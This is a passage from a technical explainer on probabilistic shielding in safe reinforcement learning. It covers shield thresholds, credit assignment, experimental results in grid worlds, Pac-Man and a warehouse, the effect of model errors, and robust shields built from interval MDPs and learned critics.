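Suppose every step gives a reward of -1 and all estimates start at 0. The agent never tries a blocked action, so the estimate for that action stays at 0, which is higher than the negative estimates for the allowed ones. If the update takes the maximum over all actions, including blocked ones, every state with a blocked action seems to be worth 0, however far it is from the target. The update must therefore consider only allowed actions.

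### Which action gets the credit under a post-shield?

A post-shield creates a different problem, because the agent chooses one action and the shield carries out another. Suppose the delivery drone proposes flying east into a building, the shield sends it north instead, and the drone earns a point. The learning algorithm can credit this point to east or to north.

If the agent credits east, it learns that proposing east in this cell is as good as proposing north. This is accurate as long as the shield stays in place, since both proposals send the drone north. But a neural network may generalize this estimate to nearby cells where the shield allows east and the drone does fly east. The estimate also becomes wrong if the designer removes or loosens the shield.

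Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the shield carries out. Q-learning can do this easily because it can learn from actions the agent did not choose. However, the agent then gets no feedback about east. If its estimate for east was initially too high, it may keep proposing east indefinitely, and the shield will have to correct it every time.

PPO also assumes that the recorded actions came from the agent's own policy. If the agent nearly always proposes east but the record nearly always contains north, this assumption is false and the updates are biased. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) mention such bias as a possible drawback of post-shields. A pre-shield with a masked version of PPO avoids it, because the algorithm sets the probability of each blocked action to zero before the agent chooses.

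The replacement action also affects exploration. Pranger and Könighofer describe three options:

- **A fixed action**, such as braking. This is simple, but an agent that often proposes dangerous actions may spend much of its training standing still.
- **The safest available action.** This tends to steer the agent away from hazards, even when a slightly riskier action would also pass the test.
- **The safe action with the highest estimated reward.** This disturbs the agent's learned behaviour least, but requires access to its estimates.

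Könighofer and colleagues also suggest choosing an allowed action similar to the one the agent proposed.

### Three thresholds for a drone in the wind

Könighofer and colleagues compared several thresholds on a task in which a drone had to deliver a package in a grid world without hitting a building. Each cell had its own wind direction, and the wind had a 5 percent chance of displacing the drone in that direction. The researchers compared an unshielded agent with agents trained with masked PPO, using pre-shields with a 20-step horizon and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

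The lower the threshold was, the fewer violations occurred during training. But the two shields that allowed some risk led to faster learning and a higher reward than either the shield with ε = 0 or no shield. The routes that the agents learned help to explain this:

| Setting | Learned route |
|---|---|
| No shield | The shortest and narrowest path, with a relatively high risk of collision |
| ε = 0.05 or ε = 0.03 | Between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls |
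| ε = 0 | All the way around the building |

The wind probability may explain why the routes differ. If a single gust can push the drone into a wall during a move, that move has a risk of at least 0.05. A threshold of 0.03 blocks it, and a threshold of 0.05 allows it only if the drone can avoid all risk afterwards. A crash that requires two gusts in a row has a probability of 0.05² = 0.0025, so both thresholds can allow a path slightly further from the walls. With ε = 0, the shield must also rule out crashes that require several gusts in a row, which makes the gap between the buildings much harder to use.

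The unshielded agent could have flown the same route as the agents with ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05. It therefore earned a lower reward because it failed to find that route or keep to it. The rewards also include the effects of random moves that agents make while exploring. Near a wall, such a move can cause a crash, and the shield blocks the most dangerous ones.

By contrast, the shield with ε = 0 prevented the agent from using the better route, so more training could not have closed the gap.

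The experiment used one map and three thresholds, so it doesn't identify the best threshold even for this task. Thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 led to similar routes, and a wide range of values may work about equally well.

### When a strict shield works well

The strictest threshold can sometimes speed up learning. In another experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, the drone had to avoid a second drone, which the shield treated as a worst-case opponent. With a classical shield, the agent learned the delivery task in a fraction of the time it took an unshielded agent, which eventually earned a similar reward. The shield handled the difficult part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

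Pranger and Könighofer found a larger difference in a grid with a patrolling adversary. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 point if the adversary caught it, and lost 0.01 points per step. With a shield threshold of 0, it quickly learned to reach the goal. Without a shield, it never learned to avoid the adversary reliably, and its reward stayed low.

In another experiment, agents learned to cross slippery tiles beside lava, where they slipped north or south with probability 0.1, depending on how the tile sloped. The general result was the same with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Shielded agents earned a high reward early in training, with few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

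| Task | Thresholds | With a shield | Without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery with a hostile drone | 0 | Fast learning | Similar reward, but much later |
| Delivery in wind | 0, 0.03, 0.05 | Best results at 0.03 and 0.05 | Lower reward than at 0.03 and 0.05 |
| Slippery tiles beside lava | 0.001, 0.01 | High reward early | Reasonable reward, continuing violations |
| Patrolling adversary | 0 | Fast learning | Persistently low reward |
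| Frozen lake | 0.075 | Agent completes the task | Agent stays near the start |

Of these tasks, only delivery in wind shows a threshold that is too strict. A threshold of 0 works well unless every policy without risk in the shield's model is slow or avoids the task.

None of these experiments varies the threshold finely enough to show where a shield starts to slow learning. Heck and colleagues varied the run limit, but their agents' policies were fixed, so their results measure how much a shield intervenes, not how well an agent learns under it.

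### Early results from Pac-Man and a warehouse

The first learning experiments with probabilistic shields used simpler agents. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), the published version of their preprint, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues trained a Pac-Man agent for 300 episodes with and without a shield that looked ten steps ahead. The agent used approximate Q-learning, which estimates rewards from a few features of the situation. Here the features were the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away.

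The agent earned 10 points for each dot and lost 1 point for each step. It earned 500 points for clearing the maze and lost 500 for being caught. The table gives averages over the training episodes.

| Maze and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
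| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −220.8 | −40.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With four ghosts, the shield raised the score by about 470 points without producing wins. Nearly every game ended with a capture, which deducted 500 points, so the shielded agent must have collected about 840 points per game before capture, net of step penalties, compared with about 371 for the unshielded agent. The shield kept Pac-Man alive long enough to eat many more dots, but the ten-step horizon was too short to prevent encirclement.

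The maze and the number of ghosts changed together, so the table does not show how much each contributed to the falling win rate.

In the warehouse, a forklift earned 20 points for loading a package, 20 for delivering it and 500 for delivering all the packages. It lost 1 point for each step and 500 for a collision, which also ended the episode. Jansen and colleagues varied how many of the crossings near the exit had a shield.

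| Shielded crossings | Average score | Share of successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −27.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 303 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 420 | 0.71 |

The third and fourth shielded crossings raised the success rate by 28 percentage points, while the next four added only 12.

These experiments do not show how the shield's strictness affects learning, because Jansen and colleagues did not compare different values of the ratio threshold δ. Their shield also loosened automatically when the agent stopped making progress, so the results combine the effects of δ, the horizon and this adjustment.

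The averages also don't show how much the agents learned. The shield was active throughout training and may have prevented many collisions that the agents had not learned to avoid. Bouton and colleagues separated the effect of restricting actions from that of learning by testing a driver that chose at random among the allowed actions. A similar test in Pac-Man would show how often an agent that has learned nothing wins with the shield.

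Jansen and colleagues write that shielded learning needs orders of magnitude fewer episodes, but they stopped training after 300 episodes in both cases. To measure a difference that large, they would have had to keep training the unshielded agent until it matched the shielded one, if it ever did.

### Loosening the shield when progress stalls

Jansen and colleagues call their adjustment of δ "iterative weakening". When the agent's performance stops improving, the shield lowers δ slightly, which allows more actions. As soon as the agent makes progress, δ returns to its original value.

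Suppose the safest action in a state has a risk of 0.1, another has a risk of 0.3, and δ starts at 0.5. The second action fails the test because 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15 is more than 0.1. Lowering δ to 0.4 gives 0.12, which is still above 0.1. At δ = 0.3 the product is 0.09, and the shield allows the action.

Lowering δ does not help if the safest action has no risk. The ratio rule then blocks every risky action for any positive δ, so lowering δ changes nothing until it reaches 0, when the shield allows every action. An agent that can always wait in a safe corner may therefore stay there, however often the shield lowers δ. The difference rule and the absolute rule don't have this problem, because raising κ or ε admits riskier actions gradually.

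Returning to the original threshold too soon can also stop the agent from finishing a risky route. If the route has a reward halfway along, collecting it counts as progress and restores the original threshold, so the shield may block the rest of the route. The designer can reduce this problem by delaying the return until the agent has passed the dangerous stretch.

### Changing the threshold as the agent improves

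Könighofer and colleagues propose adjusting the threshold to the agent's skill. The shield becomes stricter when the agent learns new behaviour that brings it close to unsafe regions, and looser as the agent gains skill.

This is almost the reverse of iterative weakening, which loosens the shield when the agent is doing badly. Each method suits a different cause of poor performance. If the shield is blocking the only useful route, more practice under the same threshold won't help, but loosening the shield might. But if the agent hasn't learned enough yet, loosening the shield gives it more ways to fail. A designer can check which cause applies by looking at how often and where the shield intervenes.

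Relative rules, and absolute rules that fall back on the safest action, always allow a safest action, even when the threshold changes. The agent can therefore achieve the lowest possible violation probability from its current state if the horizon is unlimited or counts down with each step.

Loosening the threshold at some decisions also loosens the limit on the violation probability for the whole run. With a countdown horizon and an absolute threshold that follows a fixed schedule, that probability is at most V(s₀) plus the sum of the thresholds at all the decisions. If the shield uses ε = 0.0001 for 90 decisions and ε = 0.01 for ten, the ten loose decisions add 0.1 to the limit and the other 90 add 0.009. If the schedule depends on the agent's progress, the designer can still calculate a limit by assuming the loosest threshold at every decision.

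This limit does not cover Jansen and colleagues' experiments, because their shield restarts its lookahead at every step.

### Including the goal in the specification

A shield that only prevents collisions allows the agent to stand still instead of pursuing its goal. If a warehouse robot can wait in a side corridor without risk, and entering a crossing has a risk of 0.01, a ratio shield will never let it enter. Jansen and colleagues suggest adding the agent's goal to the safety specification when the designer can express that goal in temporal logic.

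For example, the specification could require the robot to deliver its package within 50 steps without a collision, so that missing the deadline counts as a violation. While there is plenty of time, entering and waiting both have a risk of 0.01, because the robot can still enter later. At the last step when it can still enter and deliver on time, entering has a risk of 0.01 but waiting has a risk of 1. A ratio shield with δ = 0.5 therefore allows both actions at first, but only entering at that last step.

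However, the specification counts a late delivery as just as bad as a collision. Suppose the robot is late and the crossing is full of forklifts. If it waits, it will certainly miss the deadline. If it rushes through, it has a 0.6 probability of colliding and otherwise succeeds. Under the new definition, rushing is the safest action because its risk is 0.6, while the risk of waiting is 1. An absolute shield with ε = 0.05 would reject both actions, and its fallback would send the robot into the crossing.

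If an action passes an absolute threshold of ε and the robot then follows the safest plan under the new specification, the probability of a collision is still at most ε, because collisions are one kind of violation.

Jansen and colleagues also mention optimising the agent's performance while requiring it to stay sufficiently safe. This avoids having to decide how many points an accident is worth. But a shield that includes the goal needs a larger, less reusable model than one that ignores the task.

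### Does learning still converge?

Könighofer and colleagues state that a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, as long as the shield does not change. A fixed pre-shield removes some actions from the MDP, and the result is simply a smaller MDP. A fixed post-shield changes what an action does. If f(s, a) is the action that the shield carries out when the agent proposes a in state s, the agent faces an MDP with the transition probabilities

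P′(s, a, s′) = P(s, f(s, a), s′)

Convergence results for Q-learning assume that transition probabilities and rewards stay the same, so that the agent's estimates approach fixed values. Changing the threshold can change the value of the best policy. For example, an action that was valuable because it led to a shortcut loses that value if the shield starts to block the shortcut, and the agent's earlier estimates become out of date.

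A threshold that varies between states causes no such problem, since the shield makes the same decision every time the agent visits a given state. If the designer changes the threshold over time but eventually stops, the convergence argument applies from the last change onwards, provided the agent still explores enough and its learning rate meets the usual conditions. Iterative weakening may never stop changing the threshold, so the standard results don't cover it. The designer could restore a fixed MDP by adding the current threshold, and whatever determines its next change, to the agent's state.

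More generally, the state must contain everything on which the shield's decision depends. With a countdown horizon, it must include the number of steps left, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues include the current risk level for the same reason. The Pac-Man agent observed only three features, while its shield used the ghosts' exact positions, so the shield could allow different moves in situations that looked identical to the agent. The standard results would not cover this agent even with a fixed δ, because it used approximate estimates and a constant learning rate of 0.2.

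Convergence also does not bound how long learning takes. When learning does converge to an optimal policy, that policy is the best one the shield allows, which may be worse than the best policy in the original MDP.

### The best policy under a shield and under a run limit

A threshold shield may lead to a very different policy from the one a designer wants when the aim is to limit the risk of a whole run. In the earlier chain of four decisions, action A is safe and action B ends in a violation with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent earns one point each time it takes B, even if a violation follows, and nothing for A. The designer wants the violation probability of the whole run to be at most 0.1.

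Each use of B adds 0.1 times the probability that the agent gets that far to the violation probability. The violation probability is therefore 0.1 times the average number of points. Under the run limit, the agent can earn at most one point on average, which it does if, for example, it takes B in the first state and A afterwards.

| Constraint | Best policy | Average reward | Violation probability |
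|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute shield, ε below 0.1 | Always A | 0 | 0 |
| Run limit, ν = 0.1 | B once, then A | 1 | 0.1 |
| Absolute shield, ε = 0.1 or more | Always B | 3.439 | 0.344 |

No absolute threshold leads to the policy the designer wants. A strict shield prevents the agent from earning the full point it could have earned safely, while a loose one lets it earn reward by exceeding the limit.

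With the loose shield, the agent also becomes more likely to cause a violation as it learns. At the start of training, an agent that chooses between A and B with equal probability has a violation probability of 0.185. Once it has learned that B earns points, it takes B every time and the probability rises to 0.344. Counting violations early in training would therefore make the shield look safer than it is with a trained agent. If violations reduce the agent's reward enough to make B unattractive, the agent can instead become safer as it learns.

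A shield that tracks the risk level removes this conflict. With a run limit of 0.2, an agent using Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' method can earn two points on average, the most any policy within the limit can earn. However, the agent faces the harder learning problem described earlier.

*ProSh* (2025) uses a similar risk budget but learns to estimate the risk instead of computing it from a model. Before the agent picks an action, the shield adjusts the probability of each choice, mixing in a backup action where necessary. As the estimates improve, the method approaches the best policy within the budget. Until then, the agent may exceed its budget by up to γΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ measures the error in the risk estimates and γ is the discount factor for future safety costs. For γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.001, the excess can be up to 0.099.

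## What happens when the model's probabilities are wrong?

A shield uses its model to calculate the risks that it compares with its threshold. If the model's probabilities are wrong, a calculated risk can be far from the real one, even when the model checker's calculation is exact.

Suppose a drone's operator estimates the risk of crashing on a street from 100 recorded flights, four of which ended in a crash. The model gives flying down that street a risk of 0.04, and a shield with ε = 0.05 allows it. If the true risk is 0.06, the shield should have blocked the action. Mistakes like this are common when data is scarce. With a true risk of 0.06, the chance of getting an estimate of 0.05 or less is 44 percent with 100 flights and 10 percent with 1,000.

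### How errors add up over the horizon

Total variation distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. If the model gives a gust a probability of 0.01 and the true probability is 0.012, the distance is 0.002.

Suppose every transition distribution in the model is within η of the true one. Let P̂, V̂ and Q̂ be the model's values, and let eₖ be the largest error in V̂ for any state with k steps left. With no steps left, the error is 0, because the model and reality agree on which states are bad. For k steps,

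Q̂ₖ(s, a) − Qₖ(s, a) = Σ P̂(s, a, s′) · (V̂ₖ₋₁(s′) − Vₖ₋₁(s′)) + Σ (P̂(s, a, s′) − P(s, a, s′)) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

The first sum is an average of earlier errors, so its size is at most eₖ₋₁. The second is at most η in size, because all the values lie between 0 and 1. Taking the minimum over actions cannot increase the largest error. Each step therefore adds at most η to the error, so an h-step risk can be wrong by up to hη.

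The error can come close to this bound. If the model leaves out a fatal fault that occurs with probability 0.001 at every step, it can understate the risk over 20 steps by 0.0198, and the bound is 0.02.

To be sure that an action's true risk is at most ε, the designer has to check that its computed risk is at most ε − hη. The table shows the result for ε = 0.05 and η = 0.001.

| Horizon | Largest possible error | Highest computed risk that is certainly acceptable |
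|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | None |

A very small threshold therefore requires a very accurate model. With ε = 0.0001 and a ten-step horizon, η must be below 0.00001 for any action with a positive computed risk to pass. Shortening the horizon reduces the error, but it also leaves later dangers out of the computed risk.

The same argument applies to the violation probability of any fixed policy, so model errors weaken run limits too. On a mission of 1,000 steps with an error of 0.0001 per transition, the true violation probability can exceed the limit by up to 0.1.

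### Are relative rules less sensitive?

A shield that compares the risks of different actions can be unaffected by a model error that changes all the risks alike. Suppose the wind is stronger than in the model, and every true risk is 1.5 times the computed one. The detour's risk is then 0.03 instead of 0.02, and the shortcut's is 0.0525 instead of 0.035. An absolute shield with ε = 0.05 uses the computed risks and wrongly allows the shortcut. A ratio shield with δ = 0.5 makes the same decision with the computed risks as with the true ones, because the common factor cancels out. If the error instead adds the same amount to every risk, it cancels out in the difference rule.

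But the drone is still in more danger than the designer expected, and a relative rule sets no fixed limit on that danger.

When errors differ between actions, relative rules can be more sensitive than absolute ones. Q and V can both be wrong, so the difference Q − V can be off by up to 2hη. The ratio rule divides any error in V by δ. With δ = 0.1, overstating the safest value V by 0.01 raises the highest allowed risk by 0.1. Learned models are likely to have such uneven errors because an agent tries some actions far more often than others.

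### Interval MDPs

An interval MDP gives each transition probability a range instead of a single value. A robust shield assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges:

Q(s, a) = the maximum of Σ P′(s′) · V(s′) over all distributions P′ that fit the ranges

V(s) is still the minimum of Q(s, a) over the available actions. The worst-case calculation starts each probability at the lower end of its range, then gives the remaining probability to the most dangerous next states first. It cannot use the upper end of every range because the probabilities have to sum to 1.

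| Next state | Safest value | Observed frequency | Range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open air | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gap | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Crashed | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.04 |

Here the lower ends sum to 0.86, which leaves 0.14. Crashing takes 0.03 of this and reaches its upper end, and the gap takes the other 0.11. The worst-case risk is

0.80 · 0.01 + 0.16 · 0.1 + 0.04 · 1 = 0.064

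The observed frequencies give a risk of 0.039, so a shield based on them allows the action when ε = 0.05. A robust shield blocks it because the worst-case risk is above 0.05. PRISM and Storm can both compute worst-case values for interval MDPs.

### Robust shields from a fixed dataset

Galesloot and colleagues build an interval MDP from recorded data. The designer must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. For an action with n recorded uses, each range extends from the estimated probability by

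√(ln(2/δ_T) / 2n)

in both directions. Here δ_T is the permitted chance that one range misses the true probability. Galesloot and colleagues allow a total chance of 0.1 and divide it equally among all the transitions.

In a model with 1,000 transitions, δ_T is 0.0001. An action with 100 recorded uses has a margin of 0.22, and one with 10,000 uses has a margin of 0.022. Even if none of the 100 uses ended in a crash, the worst-case crash probability would be about 0.22. Other formulas give tighter bounds for rare events. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use in their 2026 robust shield, gives an upper limit of about 0.094 after 100 uses without a crash and 0.001 after 10,000.

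Galesloot and colleagues apply an absolute threshold to each action's worst-case risk, 0.01 for Pac-Man and 0.2 for three smaller benchmarks. With probability at least 0.9, all the ranges contain the true probabilities, so every action whose worst-case risk is within the threshold also has a true risk within it. Up to one dataset in ten may therefore produce a shield that allows an action it should block. The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action whose worst-case risk is within the threshold. In states without one, the shield allows the actions closest to the threshold, and the guarantee does not apply.

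The experiments combined the shield with two methods that use recorded data to improve an existing policy. Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times and also reported the average of the ten worst runs. Shielding helped most when there was little data. In Pac-Man, which had about 118,000 states, the ten worst shielded runs earned more on average than the typical unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with little data, the shielded agents avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. These results measure rewards rather than violation probabilities, so they are only indirect evidence of safety.

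More data sometimes made the shielded version of the existing policy perform worse. As the ranges narrowed, worst-case risks fell and more actions passed the fixed threshold, including some that reduced the policy's performance. A threshold that suits wide ranges can be too loose for narrow ones.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields, which enforce a run limit with 95 percent confidence, with a shield based only on observed frequencies. They tested sample sizes from 10 to 20,000 per action in each state. The frequency-based shield often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met it but earned less reward at first. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the probability ranges from small samples were too wide to build a robust shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes and three random seeds, too few to detect a violation probability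 slightly above the limit.

### When the shield blocks the data it needs

A robust shield creates a problem for an agent that collects its own data. An action the agent has rarely tried has wide probability ranges and therefore a high worst-case risk. If the shield blocks the action, the agent never collects the data that would narrow those ranges.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by letting the agent ignore the shield in 5 percent of steps, when it chooses at random from all actions, including blocked ones. Otherwise, it takes the allowed action it estimates to be best. Every 1,000 episodes, the method updates the ranges and computes a new shield. In two of the five test environments, agents that tried only actions the shield allowed missed better routes.

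This exploration adds risk, since an episode of 100 steps contains five unshielded choices on average. The paper also tests optimistic shields, which assume the most favourable probabilities in each range and so allow an action until the data shows that it is dangerous.

The default shield applies the paper's combined rule to worst-case risks over 100 steps, with ε = 0.05 and a fallback of κ = 0.01. This fallback can be very loose early on. If every action has a worst-case risk close to 1, the risks are all within 0.01 of each other and the shield allows every action.

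The default ranges have no guarantee for a finite amount of data, although they approach the true probabilities as the agent visits every transition more and more often. A variant uses the same kind of ranges as Galesloot and colleagues, with 90 percent confidence, but it sometimes had too little data for a useful shield. Neither version covers the unshielded steps.

The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times. In a task with checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy crashed in 99.2 percent of episodes without a shield, about 4 percent with the default shield, and 4.5 percent with a shield that used the true probabilities. In a choice between a safe road and a risky but more rewarding one, the default shield reduced violations from 40.1 percent to zero.

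In an aircraft task, the default shield still left a violation probability of 8.3 percent. The other aircraft moved at random, so its behaviour took longer to learn, and the shield mostly relied on its fallback. Robust shields were not always safer than optimistic ones in this task. A robust shield can keep the agent on a familiar but mediocre route and block a safer route that the agent has rarely tried.

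The gravity task also shows how the horizon affects a learned shield.

| Lookahead (steps) | Average reward | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Longer lookaheads made the agent safer, even though model errors can accumulate over more steps. They cover more distant dangers, and a robust shield counts uncertainty as additional risk, so it becomes stricter as uncertainty accumulates. With these longer lookaheads, however, the agent lost nearly all of its reward.

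More frequent updates did not reliably reduce violations. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 eliminated violations in the gravity task, but raised them from 4.5 to 9.7 percent in a task where the agent had to get around a predator. The average reward became negative in both tasks. As with a changing threshold, the agent has to adapt its policy to each new shield.

### When the possible transitions are unknown

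Ranges do not protect against a transition that is missing from the model. If an action has never led to a crash, the data alone cannot prove that it never will. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues address this by assuming that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, say 0.01. Once the lower ends of the ranges for the observed outcomes sum to more than 0.99, any other outcome would have a probability below 0.01, so the assumption rules it out.

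Tappler and colleagues learn the states and transitions as well as the probabilities. Their algorithm arranges the agent's recorded histories in a tree and merges nodes whose observed futures are statistically similar. They then compute a shield with a two-step horizon from the resulting MDP. The shield allows an action if its probability of staying safe is at least 95 percent of the highest such probability among the available actions.

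During training, the model treats an action with unknown effects as harmless so that the agent can try it, but for the final shield it treats such an action as a violation. The method has no guarantee for finite data, and its results on 24 grid maps were mixed. On the two largest maps with a zigzag route between pits, unshielded agents still could not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes, and shielded agents did better on average. On maps with slippery shortcuts, the shield made almost no difference.

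### Learned estimates instead of model checking

Some methods skip the model and train a "critic", a function that estimates long-term risk directly from experience. *ProSh* uses one to enforce a budget on the expected cost of a run, where costs further in the future count for less. Its main safety theorem states that the expected cost exceeds the budget by at most

2Δ / (1 − γ)

This is about twice the allowance given earlier. For a critic error of Δ = 0.001 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the excess can reach 0.2. As with hη, a small error grows with the effective length of the run, which here is about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps.

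This is a weaker guarantee than confidence in a set of ranges. The designer can calculate the width of a range from the number of observations, but cannot measure Δ without knowing the true risks. The theorem also limits expected cost, which generally differs from the probability of a violation. On six simulated robot tasks, *ProSh* mostly stayed within its cost limit. The exceptions included the early steps of two tasks in which a robot had to circle inside a boundary.

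*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic for whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. The critic combines the safety probabilities of the individual steps to learn the probability that the manoeuvre will finish safely.

This shield has no threshold. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each manoeuvre by the manoeuvre's estimated safety, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the agent is equally likely to choose two manoeuvres with safety probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the shield changes the probabilities of choosing them to 75 and 25 percent, so the agent still chooses the manoeuvre with a 70 percent risk a quarter of the time.

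Ascari and colleagues give no bound on the effect of critic errors, but the effect was large in their experiments. On a city map where the agent sometimes repeated its last move involuntarily, a critic trained in advance reduced violations by 98 percent compared with a shield that looked only one step ahead. A critic that learned alongside the agent reduced them by 75 percent, leaving roughly twelve times as many violations as the pretrained critic.
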